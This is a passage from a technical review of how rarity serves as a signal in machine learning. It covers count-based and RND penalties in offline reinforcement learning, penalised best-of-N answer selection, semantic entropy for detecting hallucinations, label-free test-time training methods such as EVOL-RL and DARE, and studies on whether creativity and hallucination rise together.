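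This average can be used to estimate a count, as in the coin-flipping method. If the fixed networks' outputs for a given state have mean μ and variance σ², the expected square of the average after N independent draws is μ² + σ²/N. Subtracting μ² and dividing by σ² gives 1/N. The estimate is unreliable when N is small, so DRND adds a second term that measures the distance between the prediction and μ.

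The new score made results higher and more consistent. In four of the six mazes, SAC-RND's scores had a standard deviation of at least 25 across runs, while the largest standard deviation for SAC-DRND was 10.5.

A still more recent method, from *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), goes back to counting. It compresses each state-action pair into 64 numbers, splits these into four parts, and replaces each part with the label of the nearest of 256 stored patterns, called a codebook. The four labels form a code, such as 17–203–5–88, and the method counts how often each code occurs. The penalty is β ln t/√N, where N is the code's count and t is the training step.

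The method averaged 83.3 on 15 walking and running datasets, compared with 82.3 for SAC-RND. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and we can't compare these averages with those for the 18 datasets above. Training failed with only one or two codebooks, probably because such coarse codes give untested actions the same label as common ones.

The penalty is meant to shrink as counts rise during training, but an offline dataset doesn't grow. If a count rises because the learner passes over the same records again, the penalty shrinks without any new evidence.

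### Choosing the best of many answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply the same penalty to best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to a problem, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. As N grows, it becomes more likely that one of the answers has a mistakenly high score, so accuracy tends to rise at first and then fall.

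Yu and colleagues draw on work on pessimism by Jin and colleagues from 2021. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the reward model's internal features for each answer, from its first ten layers.
2. Train a second, simpler network to predict these features on ordinary answers. These are the language model's own answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
3. Use the squared prediction error on a new answer as its penalty.
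4. Put rewards and penalties on the same scale, subtract the weighted penalty from the reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

The second network can be trained without labels showing which answers are correct. It also stays fixed once trained, which makes the method simpler than using RND for exploration.

The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

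| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best N | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, N = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, best N | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MATH-500, N = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, best N | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| BigBench-Hard, N = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

At N = 512, adding the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 13.4%. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5%, which matches the relative difference between the best accuracy with the penalty at any N, 82.6%, and the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. They also describe accuracy as rising steadily with N, although it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

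On BigBench-Hard, the reward model did so badly with 512 answers to choose from that ignoring it and using the penalty alone worked best. Selecting the most familiar answer this way gave 22.1% accuracy. This was also better than accepting the first answer, which can't have been more than 17.3% accurate, because that was the reward model's best result for any number of answers, including one.

### What the penalty detects

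Much of what the penalty detects seems to be formatting. The model was told to give its final number in a set form. In one example, a long, wrong answer not in this form ranked near the top of 1,000 by reward but 996th with the penalty. In another, a short, correct answer in the right form rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some give it in the wrong form. A simple format check might therefore achieve part of the gain.

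The choice of features also matters. Yu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with ordinary RND, in which the second network predicts the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features. They varied the weight λ from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone).

| λ | Reward-model features, N = 512 | Random features, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
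| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Random features still helped at N = 512, but they lowered the best accuracy across all values of N from 78.9% to 78.1% when λ was 0.8. The paper's appendix gives λ for the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main result of 81.1% fits 0.8, since a λ of 0.2 gave only 72.5%.

A more accurate predictor didn't improve the penalty. Copying the reward model's full architecture roughly halved the prediction error, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that the more accurate network also predicts the features of unfamiliar answers well, so its prediction error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

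The penalty also can't detect a style that the language model often uses but that is missing from the reward model's training data. This is because the penalty compares each answer with the language model's usual answers, which Yu and colleagues use as a stand-in for that data.

### What the proof assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty beats ordinary best-of-N selection in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Some directions in this space are familiar and the rest are unfamiliar. True quality is a linear function of the familiar part alone. The reward model is also linear and has the correct weights on the familiar part, but it can have any weights on the unfamiliar part.

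The second network trains only on familiar directions and learns to predict them perfectly, so its error on a new answer measures the size of that answer's unfamiliar part. The proof covers a linear network and a simple network with one hidden layer. It also requires the networks to be large enough and the penalty weight to be suitable.

Under these conditions, the expected quality gap between the best answer and the one chosen with the penalty stays below a fixed limit, however large N is. Without the penalty, the gap grows roughly in proportion to √(ln N). If the reward model's response to the unfamiliar part varies as much as true quality does, selection without the penalty achieves about 71% of the best possible expected quality at every N.

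But that quality still rises with N, because the best available answer keeps improving. The theorem therefore doesn't reproduce the fall in accuracy that the penalty is meant to prevent. It also assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, so it can't be used to estimate how often the penalty rejects a good unusual answer.

### Does the penalty reject good unusual answers?

Penalising rare states must sometimes reject good answers, because it lowers the scores of good and bad unusual answers alike. An unusual answer can still be chosen if its reward is high enough, but the required lead may be large. If the penalty has weight λ = 0.8 and the reward has weight 1−λ = 0.2, an answer whose prediction error is one standard deviation higher needs a reward four standard deviations higher to make up for it. Few answers would have such a lead, even among 512 candidates.

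A 2025 method by Huang and colleagues limits how far the selected answers as a whole can drift from the language model's usual output. Yu and colleagues make a similar objection to this method, arguing that it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly. Using the reward model's own features should make the penalty more selective, but a high prediction error doesn't show whether the reward model has scored an answer too high or too low.

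Some evidence suggests that penalties can also be too cautious in offline learning. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute their codebook penalty's uneven results to it being overly conservative on some tasks. On one dataset for a hopping robot, it scored 102.9 with a variation of 19.0 between runs, while SAC-RND scored 109.8 with a variation of 0.6.

A learner without the penalty may still fail to find the good unusual options. Suppose a familiar option is known to be worth 0.5, and 1,000 others have one record each. One of these is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, but the records have noise with standard deviation 1. The highest single record will usually be above 3, but it will belong to the good option less than 2% of the time. A learner that chooses by the highest record therefore earns less than 0.02 on average, while one that uses the lower confidence bound takes the familiar option and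 earns 0.5. Finding the option worth 1 would take more trials or an independent check.

In best-of-N selection, the penalty helps overall if the answers it rejects are correct less often than those it selects instead. This was true on GSM8K, but the gain of 9.6 points is a net figure. The penalty could have fixed about 10 wrong answers in every 100 and introduced no errors, or fixed about 20 and introduced about 10.

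The results on MATH-500 suggest that a correct answer can be selected even if few attempts reach it. No selection method got more than 14% of the problems right, but the penalty alone did better than the reward model. The penalty depends on how unusual an answer's features are, not on how many other attempts reach the same result. A correct answer that the model seldom finds can therefore avoid a large penalty if it is written in a familiar way, but may not if it uses an unfamiliar method or layout.

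## Is a rare output in an ensemble a sign of creativity or of error?

Rarity alone does not show whether an output is creative or wrong. If a model usually gets a question right, an answer it gives only once is almost certainly an error. If the model keeps making the same mistake, a rare answer can be more likely to be right than the common one, though it is still probably wrong.

An ensemble can be many outputs sampled from one model, or the outputs of several models. An answer that is rare among samples from one model usually has a low probability under that model. But when the ensemble combines several models, a rare answer may come from a single model that usually gives it.

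### How often is a singleton right?

Suppose a question has one right answer, and a model's attempts produce d distinct answers. At most one of these answers is right, so at least d − 1 are wrong. If eight attempts give five distinct answers, at least four are wrong. When several of the answers are singletons (answers that occur exactly once), most of those singletons must be errors.

The right answer may be a singleton, an output that occurs only once in a batch. If a model succeeds on one attempt in eight, a batch of eight contains one right answer on average. The right answer is missing from 34% of such batches, occurs once in 39% and occurs more than once in 26%. When it appears, it is a singleton 60% of the time.

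The chance that a singleton is right also depends on the model's mistakes. The table compares three questions, each with eight independent attempts. Errors are "scattered" if no wrong answer appears more than once. An answer counts as the most common only if no other answer ties with it.

| Right answer | One common error | Scattered errors | Most common answer is right | A singleton is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
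| 75% | 0% | 25% | over 99.9% | 0.02% |
| 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 26% | 5% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 4% | 11% |

On the easy question, a singleton (an answer that appears only once) is almost certainly wrong. On the hard question with scattered errors, the most common answer is still by far the best choice, because only the right answer can repeat. On the hard question with a common error, the most common answer is nearly always that error. A singleton is then almost as likely to be right as any other attempt, but a randomly chosen singleton is still wrong 89% of the time.

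This arithmetic applies to final answers. A problem with one right answer may have several valid solution strategies, so Hu and colleagues could reward rare strategies without assuming that rare answers are right. The arithmetic also differs from the singleton bound on hallucination, which concerns facts that occur once in the training data.

### Scattered answers as a warning

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several attempts and returns the most common final answer. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of sample to estimate whether any of the answers can be trusted.

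In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used for sampling. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

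The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups from the number of answers in each.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so differences in wording alone don't count as uncertainty. Ten wordings of one answer form one group, which gives an entropy of 0 bits. Ten answers that form five groups of two give 2.32 bits.

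Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy also outperformed a classifier trained on labelled examples of errors, though it needs no such examples itself.

Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is not suited to consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. If a model gives the same false answer ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero. The method can also group answers too finely. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

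Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.47 bits whether the nine are right or the one is. In one published example, a model gave four different functions for the protein STARD10, which transfers lipids. The high entropy was a justified warning, but one of the four answers connected the protein with lipids.

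*SelfCheck-Eval* comes closer to treating rarity itself as evidence of error. One of its modules counts how often each word fragment in a response occurs across several samples, including the response itself. It adds one to every count to avoid zeros, merges fragments with very similar meanings, and calculates each fragment's surprisal. Before merging, if the samples contain 1,000 fragments, 300 of them different, a fragment that occurs 20 times has a surprisal of about 6 bits, and one that occurs once has about 9.3 bits. The module is based on the assumption that hallucinated text has unusual word patterns. A precise technical term that only one sample uses would look just as suspicious as an invented name.

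Scattered answers are a reasonable warning when the model is guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes a common explanation for such guessing, which is that training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged refusals. But scatter is harmless, or even desirable, if the user asked for ten short-story titles.

### When whole models disagree

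Sampling one model many times can't show whether another model would answer differently. We can see what the second model adds by pooling the outputs of both and splitting the entropy of the pool into the average entropy within each model and the disagreement between them.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Pooled entropy | Average within models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y, equally often | X or Y, equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
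| Always X | Always Y | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the top row, both models give the same odds, perhaps because X and Y are both acceptable. In the bottom row, each model looks certain when sampled alone, but the two give different answers, so at least one is wrong if the question has one right answer. The part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between models is called mutual information, and it is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues note that it could replace entropy in a measure of semantic uncertainty.

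Like a low count, disagreement among ensemble members can serve as an exploration bonus if the system can check the result, or as an out-of-distribution alarm if it can't. Random network distillation (RND) is linked to ensemble variance, so it can supply a similar signal with less compute.

Neither use requires the dissenting model to be right. If five models answer yes-or-no questions, each with 80% accuracy and independent errors, a model that disagrees with the other four is right only 1.5% of the time.

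Shared misconceptions make the dissenter more credible. If 5% of the questions involve a shared misconception, and each model has only a 20% chance of answering those correctly, the lone dissenter is right 6.4% of the time overall. That is four times as often as without shared misconceptions, but still too rare to prefer the dissenter without further evidence. The more serious problem is that all five models may repeat the misconception, leaving no disagreement to signal the error.

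### Rarity as a score for creativity

Psychologists often measure originality by infrequency. They might ask people to list uses for a brick, then give credit for ideas that few others in the group suggest. Paul Silvia and colleagues criticised this method in 2008 because scores depend on sample size and because bizarre answers earn credit.

The same idea can count as original in a small study and ordinary in a large one. If one person suggests an idea that occurs to 1% of people, the chance that nobody else suggests it is about 83% in a group of 20 and 14% in a group of 200. An unworkable idea, such as using the brick as an umbrella, might count as original in groups of either size.

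Benchmarks for language models also have the second problem. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* that creativity benchmarks reward distance from common answers without checking whether the prompt permits such unusual answers. A workable repair improvised with the tools at hand can therefore score the same as a call to a software function that doesn't exist.

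In *Out-of-Class Novelty Generation*, Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçi (2017) went further than infrequency scoring and defined creativity as the generation of out-of-distribution novelty. To test for it, they held back entire classes of objects during training and checked whether a model could generate objects from those classes. For example, a model trained only on digits would score for drawing a letter but not for a meaningless scribble. This test does not depend on how rare an output is, but it can only detect kinds of novelty that the experimenters already have examples of.

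It may be hard to eliminate scribbles from a model's output without also losing some valid digits. In *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018) trained 187 autoencoders on handwritten digits, then measured what share of new digits and of 91,853 handwritten mathematical symbols each could reproduce closely.

| Model | Digits reproduced | Symbols reproduced |
|---|---|---|
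| First to cover nearly all digits | 99.5% | about 30% |
| Best compromise | 95% | about 10% |
| First to exclude 95% of symbols | about 60% | 5% |

The stricter models missed the unusual digits. Kégl and colleagues conclude that spurious outputs share structure with the training data and are not simply errors. A check with a separate classifier confirmed that most of the reproduced symbols did not look like digits, so the overlap wasn't just a labelling problem.

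The experiment supports the point about coverage better than the point about creativity. A symbol isn't necessarily useful because a model can reproduce it, and the test didn't measure how often a model would generate one unprompted. The percentages depend on how close a copy had to be to count, and the experiment included only one type of model.

Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, used an anomaly detector to find creative images. They recorded the normal range of activity for each unit inside an image generator. They then scored each new image at each unit by the share of ordinary images that activated the unit at least as strongly, so a low score marks unusual activity. The method searches for the group of images and units with the largest excess of low scores.

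People had already labelled the images from three of the generators as creative or not. The table shows how well the detector separated the creative images from the ordinary ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Image set | Groups, half creative | Groups, one-tenth creative | Single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.531 |
| Clothing | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.596 |
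| Digits and clothing combined | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.626 |

The detector could recognise a batch that contained creative images, but it was barely better than guessing on individual images. We saw a similar pattern with singletons in training data, which are more informative about a whole subject than about any one answer.

These results also come from comparing creative images with ordinary ones, so they don't show that the detector can tell a creative image from an unusual failure, which is harder. The generators produced their creative images by switching on units that normally have low activation, so a search for unusual activity may partly have detected that procedure rather than creativity.

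In a further test on generated paintings, of the images the method selected, ten volunteers rated 78% as creative. That is encouraging, but without the same figure for images the method didn't select, we can't tell how much the selection contributed.

### Putting the majority first

Training without known correct answers requires deciding how to treat rare outputs. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) treats the majority answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it. If the majority is wrong, training makes the error more common and even more likely to win the next vote.

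Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the majority vote but add a reward for novelty. Their method, EVOL-RL, works as follows:

1. An attempt without a readable final answer gets a reward of −1.
2. An attempt that agrees with the majority gets between 0.5 and 1.
3. An attempt that disagrees gets between −1 and −0.5.
4. Within each of these ranges, attempts with less familiar reasoning get more.

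To measure familiarity, the method first converts each attempt's reasoning into a list of numbers. It then averages the attempt's mean similarity to others on the same side of the vote with its similarity to the closest attempt on either side. Finally, it rescales the results so that the most novel attempt on each side gets the top of that side's range and the least novel gets the bottom.

Suppose five of eight attempts agree, three disagree, and novelty is evenly spread on both sides. GRPO then turns the rewards into the following training signals.

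| Attempt | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, most novel | 1.0 | +1.08 |
| Agrees, least novel | 0.5 | +0.42 |
| Disagrees, most novel | −0.5 | −0.92 |
| Disagrees, least novel | −1.0 | −1.58 |

A novel minority answer still loses probability, but less than a familiar one. This may not hold when answers are widely scattered. If the most common answer accounts for less than about a sixth of the attempts, the group's average reward falls below −0.5, and the most novel minority answers receive a positive signal. A large enough batch of random guesses could then train the model towards more unusual guesses.

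EVOL-RL also includes two more general ways to preserve variety. It rewards randomness in the choice of each word fragment, and it lets rare attempts with high rewards gain probability faster. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 500 mathematics problems without their answers.

| Pass@1 / pass@16 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
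| TTRL | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

EVOL-RL beat both TTRL and the untrained model, so it did more than repair damage from training. Removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 16 points. However, the novelty reward mattered less when Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Removing it then lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 37.4%, while removing the reward for randomness lowered it to 27.8%.

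They also measured how often at least one minority answer was right when the majority was wrong. Between two points in training, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. So the minority answers often included the right one. The figures don't show how many wrong answers accompanied it, and the set of questions on which the majority was wrong differed between the methods.

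To check that the variety was real, Zhou and colleagues used a larger model to compare pairs of correct solutions. The share of pairs that used different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after it. This is weak evidence, since there were only 25 and 51 pairs to compare, but it is consistent with a real increase in variety.

Their theoretical argument is less relevant to training without labels. They prove that a small enough reward for variety keeps every output correct and spreads the outputs across all the correct modes of reasoning. The proof assumes that the main reward already identifies correct outputs, which it can't do without labels.

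### Rewarding a confident minority

EVOL-RL always ranks majority answers above minority answers. In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) argue that this discards useful information. Their method, DARE, gives every answer some reward and can rank a confident minority answer first.

Let n be the number of attempts that reach an answer, M the number of attempts in total, and u the model's average uncertainty while writing those attempts. DARE gives each answer a weight of n/u, with a tiny constant added to u to avoid dividing by zero, and scales the weights so that they sum to one. It then adds an exploration bonus proportional to

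(1 − n/M)(1 − u).

DARE gives a large bonus only to answers that are both rare and high-confidence. It also removes answers whose weight falls below a threshold, then recalculates the remaining weights.

For example, suppose 16 attempts give answer A eight times with an uncertainty of 0.5, answer B four times with an uncertainty of 0.25, and four other answers once each with an uncertainty of 0.5. The weights are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.05 for each singleton. With a threshold of 0.1, the singletons drop out, leaving A and B with 0.5 each. If the bonus counts for half, A's total reward is 0.58 and B's is 0.75. Training then favours B, although A had twice as many votes.

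This method helps if confidence predicts correctness better than frequency does. Du and colleagues report that many correct minority answers have low uncertainty. But a fluent but false answer can also have low uncertainty, and their theoretical case for using the whole distribution still assumes that more probable answers are more likely to be correct. The method relaxes the majority rule but still needs some assumption of this kind.

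Across five benchmarks, DARE raised average pass@1 by 2.6 points over TTRL for one small model and by 2.0 points for another. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 19.8%. This is a 25% relative gain, but only about one more problem out of 30. The scores below show what each part of the method contributed.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
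|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| Weights and bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
| Weights and removal of rarest answers | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
| All three | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

The bonus for rare answers changed scores by −0.4 to +1.1 points. Removing the rarest answers raised scores by about one point every time. The bonus was more reliable once those answers were removed, adding 0.7 to 2.3 points. In these tests, it seemed better to encourage moderately rare answers and ignore the very rarest.

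EVOL-RL and DARE don't directly contradict each other, because they measure different things. EVOL-RL's novelty score compares chains of reasoning, so it can favour an unusual route to the majority answer. DARE's bonus depends on how rare the final answer is. Both methods need the model's common answers to be right often enough to provide a useful starting point.

### Do creativity and hallucination rise together?

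Many people expect a model that is good at inventing things to be bad at sticking to facts, and *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) found some support for this. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of several hundred factual questions that had at least three accepted answers. They measured creativity by the number of distinct correct answers and hallucination by the share of answers that were wrong.

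Both measures rose with temperature, a setting that makes sampling choose unlikely words more often as it increases. This result doesn't follow from the definitions, because more errors leave less room for creativity. If 90% of the 50 answers are wrong, at most five distinct correct ones can remain. Both measures probably rose because a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common, whether right or wrong.

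The measure of creativity is narrow, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It may also count differences in wording as creativity. They count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer, then group correct answers by the similarity of their full text. A longer statement of the same fact could therefore end up in a new group.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found a similar trade-off in stories, poems and practical problem-solving. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences in an output that were absent from the model's training data. Another language model rated quality. They combined the two in a harmonic mean,

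2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality),

which is low if either part is low. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5.

As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, originality kept rising but quality eventually fell, so the combined score rose at first and then declined. Changing the model worked better. On poetry, a 7-billion-parameter model further trained to follow instructions beat its original version on both originality and quality. The share of unseen five-word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.71, and quality from 0.39 to 0.62. This is only one pair of models, and the quality ratings matched human ones only moderately well, but the result shows that greater originality doesn't always lower quality.

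A more direct test is to apply a method designed to reduce hallucination and see what happens to creativity. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected creativity to fall. They tested three methods on programming problems and two of them on stories:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check it, answer them and then revise the draft. It generally increased creativity, by 2% to 8% in most cases and by up to 12.5% for the smallest model.
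- DoLa compares the word predictions of the model's later and earlier layers, and favours words that gain support in the later ones. It usually reduced creativity slightly, by up to 8%.
- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt. They tested it only on programming, where its effects ranged from about −5% to +3%.

These figures measure divergent creativity, meaning how varied or unusual the outputs were. For programs, it is the share of techniques in a solution that appear in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. A program with five techniques, one of them absent from the human solutions, scores 0.2 whether or not it works. A separate measure of correct solutions that obeyed the rules hardly changed.

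One method meant to improve accuracy made outputs more varied, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between accuracy and variety. But the experiment measured creativity, and doesn't show how much each method reduced hallucination on the same tasks. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa suppresses early layers that contribute to variety. When they strengthened the layers most closely linked to creative outputs and weakened the least closely linked layers, variety increased without a loss of correctness.

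### What if the prompt has to permit the invention?

Tang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that creativity and hallucination are inversely related. They tested 79 models on 80 prompts using Whiteboard, their benchmark that scores each response for both imagination and hallucination. A story prompt, for instance, includes a sheet of facts that the story must respect. The benchmark counts invention that fits the sheet as imagination and unsupported detail as hallucination.

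A comparison of seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three scoring systems gave 189 correlations across the models. Of these, 23 passed strict statistical checks, and 22 of the 23 were negative. For example, models that were better at writing stories within the given facts also added fewer unsupported details, with a correlation of −0.60. The correlation was also negative within each of the 55 individual prompts that had enough variation, with a median of −0.63.

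Part of this result comes from the scoring. One of the three systems multiplies the imagination score by a measure of how well the response follows the prompt. Another, which produced the study's strongest correlation (−0.81), subtracts a share of the hallucination score from the imagination score. Subtracting half the hallucination score would by itself create a correlation of about −0.45 if the two original scores were unrelated and equally variable.

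The remaining system makes neither adjustment, and six of its negative correlations remained after the checks, so the scoring doesn't explain all of the negative correlations. The overall correlation was much weaker with ratings from two people (−0.14) than with the benchmark's scores (−0.41). Adjusting for general ability weakened the benchmark correlation to −0.093, although the 22 specific correlations held up after the same adjustment.

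Tang and colleagues call imagination the antidote to hallucination, but acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A model that follows instructions well could score high on imagination and low on hallucination without either affecting the other. The human judges accepted about a fifth of the unsupported content, and this share hardly differed between kinds of hallucination, so no kind stood out as useful.

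### Do the definitions explain the disagreement?

| Study | What counts as creative | Must it be right or supported? | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Distinct correct answers | Yes | Temperature, layer, model | Creativity and errors rose together |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Unseen word sequences combined with quality | Partly | Temperature, prompt, model | Trade-off within a model, but better models improved on both |
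| Banerjee and colleagues | Unusual techniques or varied wording | No | Method of reducing hallucination | Depended on the method |
| Tang and colleagues | Departures that the prompt supports | Yes | Model | More imagination, less hallucination |

Different definitions of creativity explain some of the disagreement. A measure that ignores correctness can give a rare mistake full credit, while Whiteboard takes credit away for it. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because two of the studies with opposite results both required creative outputs to be right or supported.

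What the researchers varied matters at least as much. Suppose model A gives two distinct correct answers with a 20% error rate at a low temperature, and four with a 30% error rate at a high one. Model B gives five with a 10% error rate and seven with a 20% error rate at the same settings. Within each model, creativity and errors both rise with temperature. At either temperature, though, model B is more creative and makes fewer errors. The temperature results and the Whiteboard results can therefore both be correct.

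The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. He and colleagues report that larger models were more creative but also hallucinated more, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that larger models usually produced more novel work, mostly because its quality was higher. The first study compared only four LLaMA models from different generations, and the largest, LLaMA 2-13B, belonged to the oldest generation, so its extra errors may have come from its age rather than its size.
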